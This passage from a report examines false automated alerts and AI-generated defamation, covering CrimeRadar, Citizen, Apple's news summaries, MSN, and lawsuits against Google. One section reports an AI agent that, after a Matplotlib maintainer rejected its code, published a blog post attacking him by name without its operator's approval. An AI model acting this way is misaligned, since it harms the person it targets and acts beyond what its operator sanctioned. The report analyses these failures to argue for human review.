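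### Hawaii's missile alert

A person responsible for sending alerts can also make a serious mistake. On January 13, 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent the whole state a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US communications networks, investigated, and one of its lawyers presented the findings in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018).

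The night supervisor ran a surprise drill during the shift change. The day supervisor misunderstood who the drill was for and wasn't in the room to oversee it. At 8:05 a.m. the staff heard a recorded message that began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also included the words "this is not a drill". The officer at the alert terminal later said he had heard only "this is not a drill". At 8:07 he picked the live missile alert from a menu that also contained the test versions. The confirmation prompt had the same wording as the one for a test and didn't show the alert text again. He clicked yes.

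The confirmation prompt was useless because the officer who sent the alert was sure he should send it. *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018), the FCC's testimony to a Senate committee, concludes that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert. That seems right, because the other officers on duty had heard the word "exercise", which the sender had missed, and knew it was a drill. If the recording had left out that word, a second officer might have approved the alert too.

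Publishers can learn as much from the agency's slow correction. Its director told the governor at 8:09 that the alert was false. At 8:12 the agency cancelled further transmission, but a cancellation doesn't remove messages already on people's phones or notify anyone that they are safe. The agency posted a correction on social media at 8:20. The governor, who later said he hadn't known his Twitter password, shared it at 8:24.

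At 8:27 the staff met to discuss how to send a correction to phones. They decided which type of message applied, then called the Federal Emergency Management Agency and reached someone on the second attempt. Everyone on the call agreed within 45 seconds. An official started writing the correction at 8:31, and it went out at 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert.

The agency spent almost none of this time finding out whether the alert was true. It had never planned for a false alarm, so it had no correction ready and no set procedure for sending one. It has since written a template for corrections and now requires two officers to approve every alert and test. A publisher that sends push alerts also needs a correction prepared that will go to the same phones as the mistake, and someone on every shift who can send it without calling a meeting.

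### Second sources and short waits

As in the earthquake report example, a reviewer needs information from outside the feed. Schwencke had felt the earthquake, and the other Hawaii officers had heard the whole recording. Without such information, a reviewer may still notice a date eight years in the future, but software can check dates faster and more consistently.

For a big earthquake near a city, the best second source is the people who live there. USGS's *ComCat Event Terms* lists separate data feed fields for the number of people who reported feeling a quake, the number of stations used and whether a seismologist has reviewed the record. A publisher could hold any alert about a magnitude 5 or larger quake near a populated area until some felt reports arrive. This adds little delay when speed matters most, because a real large quake produces felt reports very quickly. If none arrive within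 a few minutes, a person should check the alert before it goes out.

The USGS website is a weaker check because it shares most of its data with the emails. It would have worked in 2017, when the fault was in the email software. In March 2026 the false quakes also appeared on the website, so at first it would have matched the emails.

Felt reports don't help with small or offshore quakes, which often produce none even when they are real. Here it's better to wait for the seismologists. Large, distant earthquakes sometimes fool the USGS's automatic system into reporting local ones, and staff then delete them. The USGS's list of its own errors gives or implies a removal time for nine false or badly wrong reports between 2010 and 2015:

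| Pipeline waits, then checks again | Errors already removed |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2 of 9 |
| 10 minutes | 4 of 9 |
| 15 minutes | 6 of 9 |
| 20 minutes | 8 of 9 |

These counts are approximate because several entries give only an upper limit on the minutes, and the nine errors are not a random sample because the agency chose which ones to write up. Still, they suggest that a wait of 15 or 20 minutes would stop most errors of this kind without an editor. Few readers would mind waiting that long for news of a magnitude 3.2 quake near Shaver Lake. But in 2014, the same wait would have erased the Times's entire lead on a quake that woke many people in Los Angeles, and reports from people who felt the shaking would have confirmed that quake much sooner.

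The pipeline has to check for deletions itself. In May 2015 a seismologist quickly deleted several false quakes in California, but a software problem stopped the deletion notices from reaching email subscribers. A request to the USGS data service for a deleted event normally returns an error code, which a program can easily recognize. If the Bee's bot had rechecked its posts that way, it could have marked the false ones that night.

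Expert reviewers also make mistakes. In August 2010, staff at the University of Utah's earthquake network confirmed a false quake and took about 35 minutes to cancel the report. In August 2011, an analyst accidentally deleted the report of a real magnitude 3.5 quake near San Leandro, California, and the USGS emailed subscribers that the report was being withdrawn. It restored the web page about 40 minutes later but sent no second email. When the USGS withdraws a report, an automated pipeline should therefore leave its post up with a clear note about the withdrawal, and keep checking in case the report is restored.

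## Automated reports of deaths, shootings and other violence

The earthquake and wildfire bots use records that an agency has already sorted into fields. Apps that report shootings mostly rely on police and fire radio, where people speak in codes over poor connections about unconfirmed events. A few publishers use old posts or scraped web pages instead. Radio, old posts and scraped pages have all led software to announce shootings that never happened.

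### From radio call to push alert

The audio often comes from Broadcastify, a website that streams emergency radio, much of it from volunteers with their own receivers. Software strips out silence and static, and a speech-to-text model transcribes the rest. A language model then summarizes anything that looks like an incident. The software finds an address, maps the incident and may send a push alert to people nearby. STRV, a contractor that built such a system for the crime app Citizen, used OpenAI's Whisper model for the transcripts and says its filtering cut radio noise by 80 to 98 percent.

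Errors can enter before any AI is involved, because some radio traffic comes from training exercises. In January 2026, residents of Frederick, Colorado, got an alert about a downtown commercial fire that firefighters were only simulating, according to Firehouse's *AI-Powered Alert Apps Issue Inaccurate Incident Notifications in CO*. In July, an AI-generated alert in Waco, Texas, reported that a police officer had been shot, but this too was a training exercise (Leh, 2026, *Waco police warn residents about AI-generated crime alerts*). These mistakes resemble source errors, since even a perfect transcript would have described an emergency.

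The receivers can also jumble separate calls. KD0FEO started a long discussion of such problems in *CrimeRadar*, a thread on a radio hobbyists' forum. One volunteer there said the software they used can play police, fire and ambulance clips back to back, and that this causes the AI to make mistakes.

Later steps add errors when the software generates text. In Boulder, Colorado, the app CrimeRadar reported that a firefighter had gone to the hospital after a medical emergency. The fire department thought the software had mistaken "fire rider", a term for a firefighter who rides along in an ambulance, for "firefighter". The summary added that the firefighter's condition "was not disclosed", as if a reporter had asked about it. In nearby Longmont, the same app reported an apartment fire from a recording that gave no location.

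### Citizen

In August 2025, 404 Media's *Citizen Is Using AI to Generate Crime Alerts With No Human Review* reported, citing three sources, that Citizen's software wrote and sent alerts before any employee had seen them. One source said speed was the priority. In one case, the software turned "motor vehicle accident" into "murder vehicle accident". Other alerts contained gory details, license plates and people's names. Staff added context from later radio clips and removed the private information only after users had received the alerts.

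A gruesome description of a body is the worst kind of error to leave for later review, because it can't be taken back once the victim's sister has read it. If an alert gives the wrong street, a correction a few minutes later still helps people who haven't left home yet.

"Murder vehicle accident" would also have been easy to catch, since any English speaker would see that it was wrong. Citizen evidently knows how to arrange such a check. It sells businesses a separate feed of incidents that, according to its sales page, goes through "AI and human verification before distribution". The page has no date, so this may be a newer practice. But if a person can verify incidents for corporate customers, Citizen probably doesn't do the same for the public because of the cost.

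### CrimeRadar

CrimeRadar's best-known error occurred in December 2025, when a police officer from Bend, Oregon, accidentally set off a "man down" alarm at "Shop with a Cop", a charity event where officers take children to buy toys. The software transcribed the event's name as "shot with the cop", and the app sent an alert suggesting that someone had badly hurt an officer.

BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking unit, found that the AI app CrimeRadar had repeatedly sent out false or misleading crime alerts, according to The Shib Daily's *AI Crime App CrimeRadar Sparks Panic With False Alerts, Company Issues Apology* (2025). The app had more than 2 million users at the time. The company apologised for "serious transcription issues", said it had upgraded its audio processing, and promised to let police and residents submit corrections.

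Better transcription wouldn't necessarily have prevented that month's false report in Columbia, Missouri. On the morning of December 9, CrimeRadar alerted users that someone had shot a 17-year-old downtown at 7:13. ABC17 News' *Columbia Police Department warns of AI dangers following false shooting report* (2025) reported that, according to the city's police, the app had drawn on dispatches from Randolph, Jackson, Perry and "Genevieve" counties. Columbia isn't in any of them. Jackson County is around Kansas City, and KBIA's *AI crime app spreads false report of downtown shooting* notes that Missouri has a Ste. Genevieve County but no Genevieve County. It's unclear whether anyone had shot a teenager in one of those places. A hold rule could stop any report of violence whose audio comes from a different county than the one on the map.

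The upgrade didn't fix transcription either. On April 10, 2026, CrimeRadar falsely reported a shooting at Mount Vernon Elementary School in Missouri. Officers say "show me out at" a place to have the dispatcher log them there, and the software had transcribed this as "shooting at". In a statement that the county sheriff published (DeLay (2026), in *Statement from CrimeRadar regarding false report at Mt. Vernon Elementary School*), the company said that the system corrected the alert as soon as users flagged it, and that the company had strengthened its checks on any incident involving schools and firearms.

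Seventeen days after that false alert, the police chief in Orange, Massachusetts, radioed for a car to check whether a certain person was at Town Hall. The software turned the person's name into "shooter at Town Hall". The report spread on social media, and the police in the next town called to ask about an active shooting. *Local police chiefs weigh in on pitfalls, benefits of AI scanner apps* (Hoffman, 2026) quotes a CrimeRadar spokesperson as saying that the report hadn't triggered the app's "escalation criteria for high-stakes incidents".

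The company's defence shows that its hold rule is far too narrow, because it let "shooter at Town Hall" through. The company says it sends some incidents to a person, such as those involving children, but it would be more useful to base the rule on what the summary claims. Any summary that says someone has a gun, has fired one or has died should be held for a person's approval, whatever location the software assigns.

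### Old posts and scraped stories

In autumn 2025, the neighbourhood app Nextdoor sent an alert about an active shooter at a federal facility in Boulder. Samdesk, the AI service that generates alerts for Nextdoor, had picked up an old online post, according to the Boulder police. Residents called dispatch, and officers rushed to find out what was happening. As in the United Airlines case, software treated an old item as new. Checking the post's date should have exposed the mistake.

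After the police complained, Nextdoor added what it calls additional verification layers for mass shootings and wildfires. It also gave local agencies a map of its alerts where they can flag or correct mistakes. The company says people oversee the alerts "as needed", which doesn't make clear whether anyone has to approve a mass-shooting alert before it goes out. The map will mostly speed up corrections, since officers can flag an alert only if they are looking at the map.

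The news app NewsBreak published a story about a killing in Bridgeton, New Jersey, that never happened. The story described a resident with multiple gunshot wounds in a house on West Broad Street and an investigation by the county prosecutor, New Jersey 101.5 reported. *Top news app in US has Chinese origins and writes fiction*, The Standard's reprint of a June 2024 Reuters investigation, says that NewsBreak published the story on December 24, 2023, and removed it four days later, a day after the police called it entirely false.

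NewsBreak called the killing a "Christmas Day Tragedy" in its headline, but if Reuters has the dates right, it published the story a day before the supposed event. A rule rejecting anything dated in the future would have stopped both this story and Quakebot's report of a 2025 earthquake.

NewsBreak blamed the website the story came from, whose operators didn't respond to Reuters. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1554* (2026) notes that nobody has identified how much AI contributed to the app's errors, so this one could have come from the source website or from AI generation. NewsBreak may also be connected to CrimeRadar. The internal name of CrimeRadar's Android app contains "newsbreak", according to NowSecure's *CrimeRadar*, though that doesn't prove common ownership.

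In the newest case, from December 2026, the police chief of Delmont, Pennsylvania, said that Life360, a location-sharing app, was sending residents fictitious alerts about robberies, assaults and shots fired. The chief didn't know how or why, according to WPXI's *Delmont residents report getting fake crime alerts in Life360 app, police say* (2026). The cause is still unknown, but the alerts could describe real crimes from another town, as may have happened in Columbia.

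### Why casualties need their own class

Early reports of casualties are unusually likely to change. Dispatchers repeat what callers tell them, and some of it will be wrong or incomplete until crews arrive. Two callers may describe the same victim, and an injured person may die an hour later. A pipeline that publishes the first death toll therefore has to keep updating it, and people who saw only the push alert will still have the old number.

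A true alert can also do harm if it reaches the family before the police do, even if it names no one. A report that someone has shot an officer in Bend could refer to only a limited number of people, and their families know who is on shift. Sheila Miller, the Bend police's communications manager, called the false alert "really scary" for police spouses and relatives, as Tangermann reports in *AI Is Mangling Police Radio Chatter, Posting It Online as Ridiculous Misinformation*.

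People also act on these reports, sometimes dangerously. When a San Antonio school sent out a lockdown alert in September 2022, parents rushed there. Some struggled with police officers and one man put his fist through a window, according to Education Week's *‘Swatting’ Hoaxes Disrupt Schools Across the Country* (2022). The false report of a shooting came from a phone call, not software, but a parent who gets an alert from an app has the same reason to rush to the school. Audacy's *AI system erroneously sends school shooter message, terrifying parents and kids* reported that the Mount Vernon alert also caused a panic among parents.

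The police then have to deal with the panic. The dispatch supervisor in Greenfield, Massachusetts, said that residents who phone to check an app's report can tie up dispatchers needed for emergencies, though Greenfield hasn't had such calls. A later forum thread recounts that KD0FEO, a volunteer in Minnesota, got messages for almost two hours after CrimeRadar reported a fire department's drill as real (Enforcer52, in *CrimeRadar has apologized for the distress caused by false crime alerts*). These burdens fall on people who never chose to use the app.

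Corrections work badly for these reports. CrimeRadar and Nextdoor say they remove posts they find to be wrong, but a spokesperson for the Boulder police objected that a removal doesn't tell anyone whether the reported event happened. A parent who returns to the app and finds the alert gone might conclude that it was false or that the app has stopped working. Many people will have seen only a screenshot on Facebook or Reddit, where no correction from the app will reach them. Casey Fiesler, who studies AI ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder, told Colorado Hometown Weekly, whose article Firehouse republished, that even if the original poster corrects a claim, the correction won't reach everyone who saw it.

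### The case for speed

An accurate alert about a gunman can keep someone from walking into the gunfire, and it is most useful in the first few minutes. Citizen advertises that its users may hear about a crime before the police respond. CrimeRadar says users report that the app helps them avoid places where incidents are happening.

Some of CrimeRadar's reports are accurate. In Greenfield on July 30, 2026, a man in a convenience store allegedly put on a ski mask, showed a bread knife and destroyed property. CrimeRadar's summary matched the police account and would have been useful to anyone about to go to the store. But the app gave the time as 6:32 p.m., although the emergency call came in at 9:32 p.m. The three-hour gap matches the difference between Pacific and Eastern time, so a time-zone setting may have been the cause. Anyone who read the report at 9:35 would have thought the danger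 was three hours old.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many alerts are correct. CrimeRadar posted about 60 reports for the Longmont area on one Wednesday in February 2026, including accurate ones about medical emergencies, an assault and a roadside fire. Perhaps a dozen reports of shootings are known to be false, out of a total that must be enormous. These are a skewed sample, because police departments warn the public about false alerts but have no reason to announce correct ones. Many false alerts probably go unnoticed. The app's rating of 4.9 out of 5 on Apple's store is weak evidence of accuracy, since most reviewers can't tell whether the shooting they read about took place.

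With the invented costs from the earlier shooting-alert example, sign-off is worthwhile if more than about one alert in 290 is seriously wrong. An independent auditor could compare 1,000 shooting alerts with police records. If all 1,000 were true, the auditor could be about 95 percent confident that the error rate was below 0.3 percent, and there would be a reasonable case for publishing the alerts automatically. Some alerts would be hard to classify. In May 2026, CrimeRadar reported a call from a crisis hotline about a possible shooting in Orange, but the police chief found nothing like it in the department's records. The call might have concerned another town, or the software might have garbled it beyond recognition.

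### Labels, short holds and phone calls

Labeling an alert as unconfirmed is a safeguard that adds no delay. CrimeRadar already does something similar by printing a notice above each summary that the text is AI-generated from dispatch audio and not an official report. CrimeRadar says this disclaimer has been there since the app began, so the panics in Mount Vernon and elsewhere happened with it in place. The Bridgeton story also carried a notice that it might contain errors, according to The Star's *US cops say ignore AI-generated story of shooting that never happened* (2023), and still circulated on social media.

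Part of the problem is that CrimeRadar's label appears when a user opens the alert for details, so someone who reads only the push alert may never see it. Starting the alert with "Unconfirmed radio report" would be better, and the words would still be visible in a screenshot. They would help someone deciding whether to walk down a certain street, but they wouldn't do much for a parent, who will reasonably drive to the school even if there is only a 5 percent chance that the report is true.

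A short hold before publishing would prevent more errors. A real shooting, unlike a call of "Show me out at", is quickly followed by more radio traffic, as officers ask for ambulances and dispatchers send more cars. Software could wait a minute or two for a second transmission that fits the first, and pass the item to a person if none came. This wouldn't prevent false reports of drills, which generate plenty of matching traffic. The founder of Broadcastify said CrimeRadar had acted to remove sensitive channels, which should help when crews train on a separate channel.

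In some cities, adding two minutes for a check would hardly matter. Broadcastify lets agencies that stream their own audio delay it by up to 30 minutes, and the City of Burbank in California delays its police audio by 15. An app that relies on Burbank's stream already can't warn anyone in the first 15 minutes. Volunteers' streams are probably much closer to live.

During those two minutes a person can listen to the clip. The recording from Bend is murky, but the Athol Daily News describes it as clear enough for a listener to make out "Shop with a Cop". The workload looks manageable if only violent incidents need a listener. If one in twenty of Longmont's 60 daily posts reported a shooting or a death, there would be three clips a day to check. At a minute each, one person could cover a hundred such areas in five hours. But the app would need someone on duty all night.

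A call to the local police is slower but catches more. The table gives a rough judgment of how each check would have done.

| False report | What went wrong | Would looking at the source expose it? | Would a call to local police expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bend | Misheard event name, accidental alarm | Yes | Yes |
| Mount Vernon | Misheard radio phrase | Yes | Yes |
| Orange | Misheard name | Probably | Yes |
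| Columbia | Audio from other counties | Yes | Yes |
| Waco | Drill taken as real | Only if someone mentioned the drill | Yes |
| Boulder | Old post taken as new | Yes, from its date | Yes, after some delay |
| Bridgeton | Unknown | Yes, from its date | Yes |

Checking the source would probably have caught six of the seven errors. These errors became known because they were easy to disprove, so the table makes both checks look somewhat more effective than they are.

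Calling about every report of shots fired would add to the burden on dispatchers, who often can't disclose details anyway. It makes more sense to call only about reports of an active shooter, an attack at a school or the shooting of an officer. These are rare, and publishing a false one would bring dispatch dozens of calls from residents instead of one from the publisher. During the call, the app could show that police are responding near a certain corner, without mentioning the shooting, if the radio traffic clearly supports that much. That would give passers-by most of the benefit, but it wouldn't work for a school, where parents would guess the rest.

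An app should pass on alerts that an agency writes and sends itself without this wait, because a person with access to the facts has already approved them. Amsterdam News (2025) reported that New York City's police, fire and emergency management departments began sending official alerts through a Citizen account in 2025 and used it during that summer's mass shooting on Park Avenue.

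## Automated statements about named people and businesses

Most of the false shooting alerts named nobody, so they frightened many people briefly. A false automated statement about a named person or business does most of its harm to that one victim, and the harm can last for years. Several different faults produce these errors, and an editor's approval would stop some errors much more reliably than others.

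### Wrong titles, wrong faces and wrong words

In 2024 Hoodline, the site that later repeated the Sacramento Bee's false fire report, published a story saying that the district attorney of San Mateo County, California, faced a murder charge. The district attorney's office had posted on X about its case against someone else. Techdirt's *AI Sludge Local News Site Hoodline Falsely Accuses San Mateo DA* (2024) reports the most likely explanation, which came from a Bluesky user. The post began with the defendant, and the software apparently joined the account's name, "San Mateo County District Attorney", to the words that followed. Hoodline hasn't confirmed this, but it fits the story, which put the district attorney's title in front of the defendant's real name.

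A simple lookup would have caught this generation error, because the district attorney is Stephen Wagstaffe. Just reading the story might not have been enough to catch it. Techdirt's writer, who lives in the county, first wondered whether the office had handed the case to another prosecutor to avoid a conflict of interest, and realised the mistake only further down the story. The writer hadn't noticed the tiny "AI" icon next to the byline.

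A story can also accuse someone without naming them. On October 11, 2023, Microsoft's news portal MSN carried an article headlined "Prominent Irish broadcaster faces trial over alleged sexual misconduct", with a photograph of Dave Fanning, a presenter at the Irish public broadcaster RTÉ. The defendant was a different broadcaster, whom the court acquitted, according to The Irish Times' *RTÉ's Dave Fanning initiates defamation case after his photo appeared in article* (2024). The text did not name the defendant for legal reasons, so the photograph was the only identification. RTÉ reported that the alleged offences involved a child under 12.

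The article came from BNN, a Hong Kong news site, and Fanning began proceedings against both BNN and Microsoft. His solicitors believed that an AI program for aggregating stories had malfunctioned, according to The Journal's *Dave Fanning files defamation case over publication of news story*. That is only one side's account, but software that searches for a picture to go with "Irish broadcaster" could easily make this mistake. Any Irish editor would have recognised Fanning and stopped the story, but an editor in Hong Kong might have seen nothing wrong.

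Apple's case is different because editors had already approved the original text. In December 2024, an iPhone feature that condenses notifications turned a BBC headline into a false report that Luigi Mangione, accused of killing UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, had shot himself. The feature also produced false alerts that the darts player Luke Littler had won a final he hadn't yet played and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, according to Mediaite's *Apple Suspends AI News Alerts After False BBC Story*. Ken Schwencke, the programmer who built Quakebot, spotted an alert that turned a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant into "Netanyahu arrested".

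As Willison (2024) understood it, a small language model on the phone wrote these summaries. If so, no editor at the BBC or Apple could have seen one before the reader did. The BBC complained in December, and Apple promised in January to make the AI's role clearer, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. After more criticism, Apple suspended the summaries for all news and entertainment apps. An editor's sign-off protects only the words the editor saw. If software rewrites them afterwards and nobody can check the result, the sensible choice is to leave news out of the feature, which Apple could have done from the start.

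Rewriting also caused the most offensive of these errors. When the former basketball player Brandon Hunter died in 2023, MSN ran an obituary with the headline "Brandon Hunter useless at 42". It came from a sports site called Race Track and had the byline "Editor", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft News (MSN) published a garbled AI-generated article*. Scientific American's *Don't Blame AI. Plagiarism Is Turning Digital News into Hot Garbage* argues that the cause was probably an article spinner, an old kind of program that hides plagiarism by swapping words for synonyms, rather than AI, which many people blamed. The word "dead" in the original headline had become "useless", and Hunter's 67 games had become "67 video games". MSN published dozens of such articles that week, and apparently nobody there noticed until the obituary caused an outcry.

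Anyone who glanced at that headline would have blocked it. A modern language model makes errors that are harder to see. Charles Seife, who wrote the article, asked ChatGPT for an obituary of Hunter. The prose was clean and dull, and it credited Hunter with founding a charity called the Brandon Hunter Foundation. Seife could find no mention of the charity except in another garbled obituary. An invented charity is much less cruel than "useless", but an editor in a hurry would probably let it through.

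Harm to businesses can be easier to measure. Clairvoyant Brewing Company in Boise, Idaho, announced one January that it would close, then reached a deal with its building's owner and announced in February that it would stay open. The Idaho Statesman, a McClatchy newspaper, reported both correctly. In June it published a list, compiled by an AI tool from its reporters' earlier stories, that again listed the brewery as closing. Mike Edmondson, a co-owner, told The Stranger that sales had since been down 20 to 50 percent, depending on the month, and that people still called at least once a week to ask whether the brewery was open.

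The list probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because some customers may have stayed away because of the true announcement in January. Editors usually review these lists, so an editor may have read the item before it went out. An editor who checked it against the January story would have found that it matched. The reporters who wrote the original stories would be more likely to remember the February one, but they don't usually see the lists before publication.

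### An attack that nobody ordered

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting software Matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking him by name (Willison, 2026). The post accused him of "gatekeeping" and of rejecting the code only because AI had written it, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. Ars Technica then covered the attack and published invented quotations attributed to Shambaugh.

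The agent's operator later came forward in an anonymous statement, which Shambaugh reproduces in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared, but had told the agent to blog frequently. When the agent reported comments on its code, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's configuration file included the line "Don't stand down", along with instructions to have strong opinions and not to be an asshole.

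Shambaugh puts the odds at 75 percent that the agent wrote the attack post without the operator's direction or approval, 20 percent that the operator directed or approved it, and 5 percent that a person was posing as an agent. An earlier post on The Shamblog gives some of the evidence: the agent was active day and night for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours in. These are one man's estimates, and the operator has an obvious reason to play down any involvement. If the operator's account is true, the agent could choose its own subjects, research them and publish without any check, and its owner left it running for six days after the attack.

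### Why a name raises the cost

A false story about a person does little harm to readers who don't know them, but it can keep harming the person because employers, landlords and clients may find it later. If ten of them search for the person's name each year, and one in ten backs away after finding a false accusation of fraud, the person loses about one job, flat or contract a year for as long as the page stays up, even if nobody else reads it. A false traffic report doesn't cause this lasting harm, because people don't look up old traffic reports.

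Removing a page may not end the problem, because other sites copy it. Fanning's picture appeared on MSN as well as BNN, and Google News recommended the Hoodline story. The article about Fanning was gone the day after it appeared, but anyone who saw it and never heard about the mistake could still connect him with the trial.

Corrections have the same problem. The brewery's customers believed it was closing, so they had no reason to look for a correction. Shambaugh spent hours on the day of the attack writing a reply, which he says has worked "for now". But he already understood how such agents worked and had time to respond, and he doubts that the next thousand targets will be ready. All this evidence is anecdotal and overrepresents failed corrections, because people whose corrections worked have less reason to talk to a reporter or a lawyer.

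Even a cautious estimate of the brewery's losses strongly supports checking. Suppose, with invented figures, that the brewery normally sold $30,000 of beer a month, lost 20 percent of that for six months, and half of the loss was due to the list. The error then cost it $18,000. Calling the brewery costs about $5 of an editor's time, and publishing the list an hour later does little harm. If calling would catch 90 percent of false closure reports, it is worthwhile when more than about one report in 3,200 is wrong. If the error cost only a tenth as much, the threshold would still be about one in 320.

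### Defamation law and the unread item

Defamation law lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputations. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) lists five things a plaintiff in Delaware has to show: the statement was defamatory, it reached a third party, it referred to the plaintiff, the third party understood that it was defamatory, and it caused injury. A plaintiff can show all five even if the publisher never read the item.

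Whether anyone read an automated statement before it was published matters more for fault. In the United States, a public figure has to prove actual malice, meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. For a private person, carelessness about the truth can be enough, as in Tennessee.

The actual malice rule can give publishers a reason not to review items before release. A publisher that never opened an item can't have known it was false, and US courts haven't generally treated a failure to check as reckless. A senator might therefore find it harder to win a lawsuit over an unread item than over one that an editor read, doubted and released anyway. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* suggests that courts could instead ask whether a company was reckless in designing or deploying software likely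 to produce falsehoods, or in leaving them uncorrected after a complaint. Under that approach, a publisher whose pipeline falsely accused someone last month would have trouble defending its decision to keep running it unattended. Publishers are in a weaker position against private people anyway, since releasing a murder accusation that nobody has read seems plainly careless.

US plaintiffs have so far struggled to win such cases. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT linked him to fraud and embezzlement, but lost because he hadn't proved actual malice. As of October 2025, no US court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*.

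In the second lawsuit, which is before Judge Adams, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over 22 statements from its AI tools, including false accusations of rape and an invented criminal record. He says that he had complained publicly since December 2023 and that Google's lawyers received letters from him on July 31 and August 12, 2025. The first of the 22 statements dates from August 14. If he can prove he gave these warnings, Google will find it hard to argue that nobody there knew of the problem. His evidence of how far the statements spread is weaker, and rests partly on an "admission" generated by Google's AI that 2,843,917 people had received them. Google replied, reasonably, that he could hardly rely on the software for this while accusing it of making things up.

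In July 2026 the judge refused to dismiss Starbuck's case against Google. This doesn't mean Google is liable, because at this stage the judge had to accept Starbuck's account as true and ask only whether he could conceivably win. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) calls Delaware's rules for letting a case proceed unusually permissive. It also explains why Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, doesn't protect a company's own AI-generated text.

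A Minnesota case may test what such errors cost a business. The company LTL LED alleges that a Google AI tool falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued it for deceptive practices, and that customers then cancelled contracts. LTL LED is seeking more than $100 million, and a federal court sent the case back to the state courts in January 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*.

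A regional court in Munich went further on May 28, 2026, holding Google directly liable for its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. The summaries had linked two related publishing companies to subscription scams. The publishers said the software had confused them with unrelated firms. In the judgment, LG München I (2026), the court treated the summaries as Google's own content and ordered the company not to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court rejected Google's argument that users could check the results themselves, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). ASIS International reported that Google planned to appeal.

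PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* sets out the court's reasons: the summaries are newly worded, they include claims that appear in none of the sources, and victims would otherwise have no remedy. A newspaper is already responsible for what it prints, so the first two reasons matter more to portals and aggregators. A portal that republishes an article unchanged may still have some protection as a host, but it will probably lose that protection if its software rewrites the text.

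The Munich case also involved a slow correction. The companies' lawyers complained on February 2. The same day, Google replied that it couldn't handle complaints sent to that address and directed the lawyers to an online form. The companies say a similar summary was still appearing on February 10. On February 24, Google asked for more information.

Other German courts have reached similar conclusions. A Hamburg court held the operator of the chatbot Grok liable for a false claim that an association received government funding, according to OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026). In a case about misleading advertising rather than defamation, another court rejected a medical practice's argument that its website's chatbot was a third party, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). A court would probably also reject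 a publisher's attempt to blame its software.

The case closest to a publisher releasing an item unread is Australian, and the court decided it on the question of harm. A website called MyLocalPages used about 60,000 articles as filler. One reported that a consultant had defrauded a department store. An AI tool had produced it by rewording a newspaper story, and the result stated that the consultant "will attraction soon after remaining uncovered responsible". She sued and lost. The Federal Court of Australia said in *Selkirk v Hocking (No 2)* (2023) that few people had read the article, that there was no evidence anyone thought less of her because of it, and that she had admitted to multiple acts of deception. Most of Australia now requires proof of serious harm to reputation, so the court did not have to decide whether the site's defences would have worked.

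Ireland is easier on plaintiffs. Its High Court awarded €40,000 to a heating company over comments that were online only briefly, and the company didn't necessarily have to show lower sales, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *'Fair reporting' defence omitted in draft bill* (2025).

Publishers shouldn't use the risk of a lawsuit to estimate how much harm an error would do. In most common-law countries, defamation law doesn't protect the dead, so Hunter's family would have had no claim over the obituary. The brewery might not have a defamation claim either, because closing isn't disgraceful. It could sue over false statements that damage a business, but such claims usually require proof of malice. The publisher might therefore have owed no damages for two of the clearest harms in these cases.

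### Which names should wait

The simplest hold rule would stop every item that names a person or business. Suppose a publisher's pipeline produces 1,000 items a day: 600 sports reports, 200 company results, 150 weather and traffic items, and 50 items about police, councils and local people. Sports reports name players and company results name companies, so the rule would stop about 850 items. At two minutes each, checking them would take about 28 hours of work a day. Reviewers would spend most of that time on sentences like "Smith scored in the 40th minute", where an error does little harm. The rule would also have missed the article about Fanning unless it covered photographs.

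Holding items that name someone only when certain topics come up takes much less reviewer time. If that stopped 60 of the 1,000 items, one person could check them in two hours. US defamation law gives some support for choosing by topic. Many states don't require proof of financial loss for certain categories of statement, traditionally accusations of crime, sexual misconduct, having a shameful disease or being unfit for one's profession. The table compares six possible triggers.

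| Trigger | Cases it should have held | Harmless items it would also hold | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | Hoodline, Fanning | Sports reports with words like "stole" and "shot" | Any accusation, arrest, charge or lawsuit involving a named or pictured person or a business |
| Death | Hunter | Anniversaries and history | Search the source as well as the finished text |
| Health | Mangione | Routine sports injuries | Illness, addiction and self-harm, but not injuries that a team has announced |
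| Sexual conduct | Fanning | Very few | Include claims about sexual orientation, as with Nadal |
| Minors | Fanning | Nearly all school sport | Any child who is a victim, a suspect or a patient |
| Direct quotation | None of these | Most match reports and council stories | Hold only quotations that don't appear word for word in the source |

The Hunter obituary shows why a rule that looks for words about death should search the source. The spinner had replaced "dead", so the original headline would have triggered the rule but the new one would not.

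The quotation check needs a person only if it finds a mismatch. *AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the New York Times attributed words to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre that came from an AI summary of his views. The check could have flagged those words, but it needs a full transcript or document to search, and it wouldn't catch a real quotation attributed to the wrong speaker. An accurate quotation can also contain a false accusation, so the other triggers should apply inside quotation marks too.

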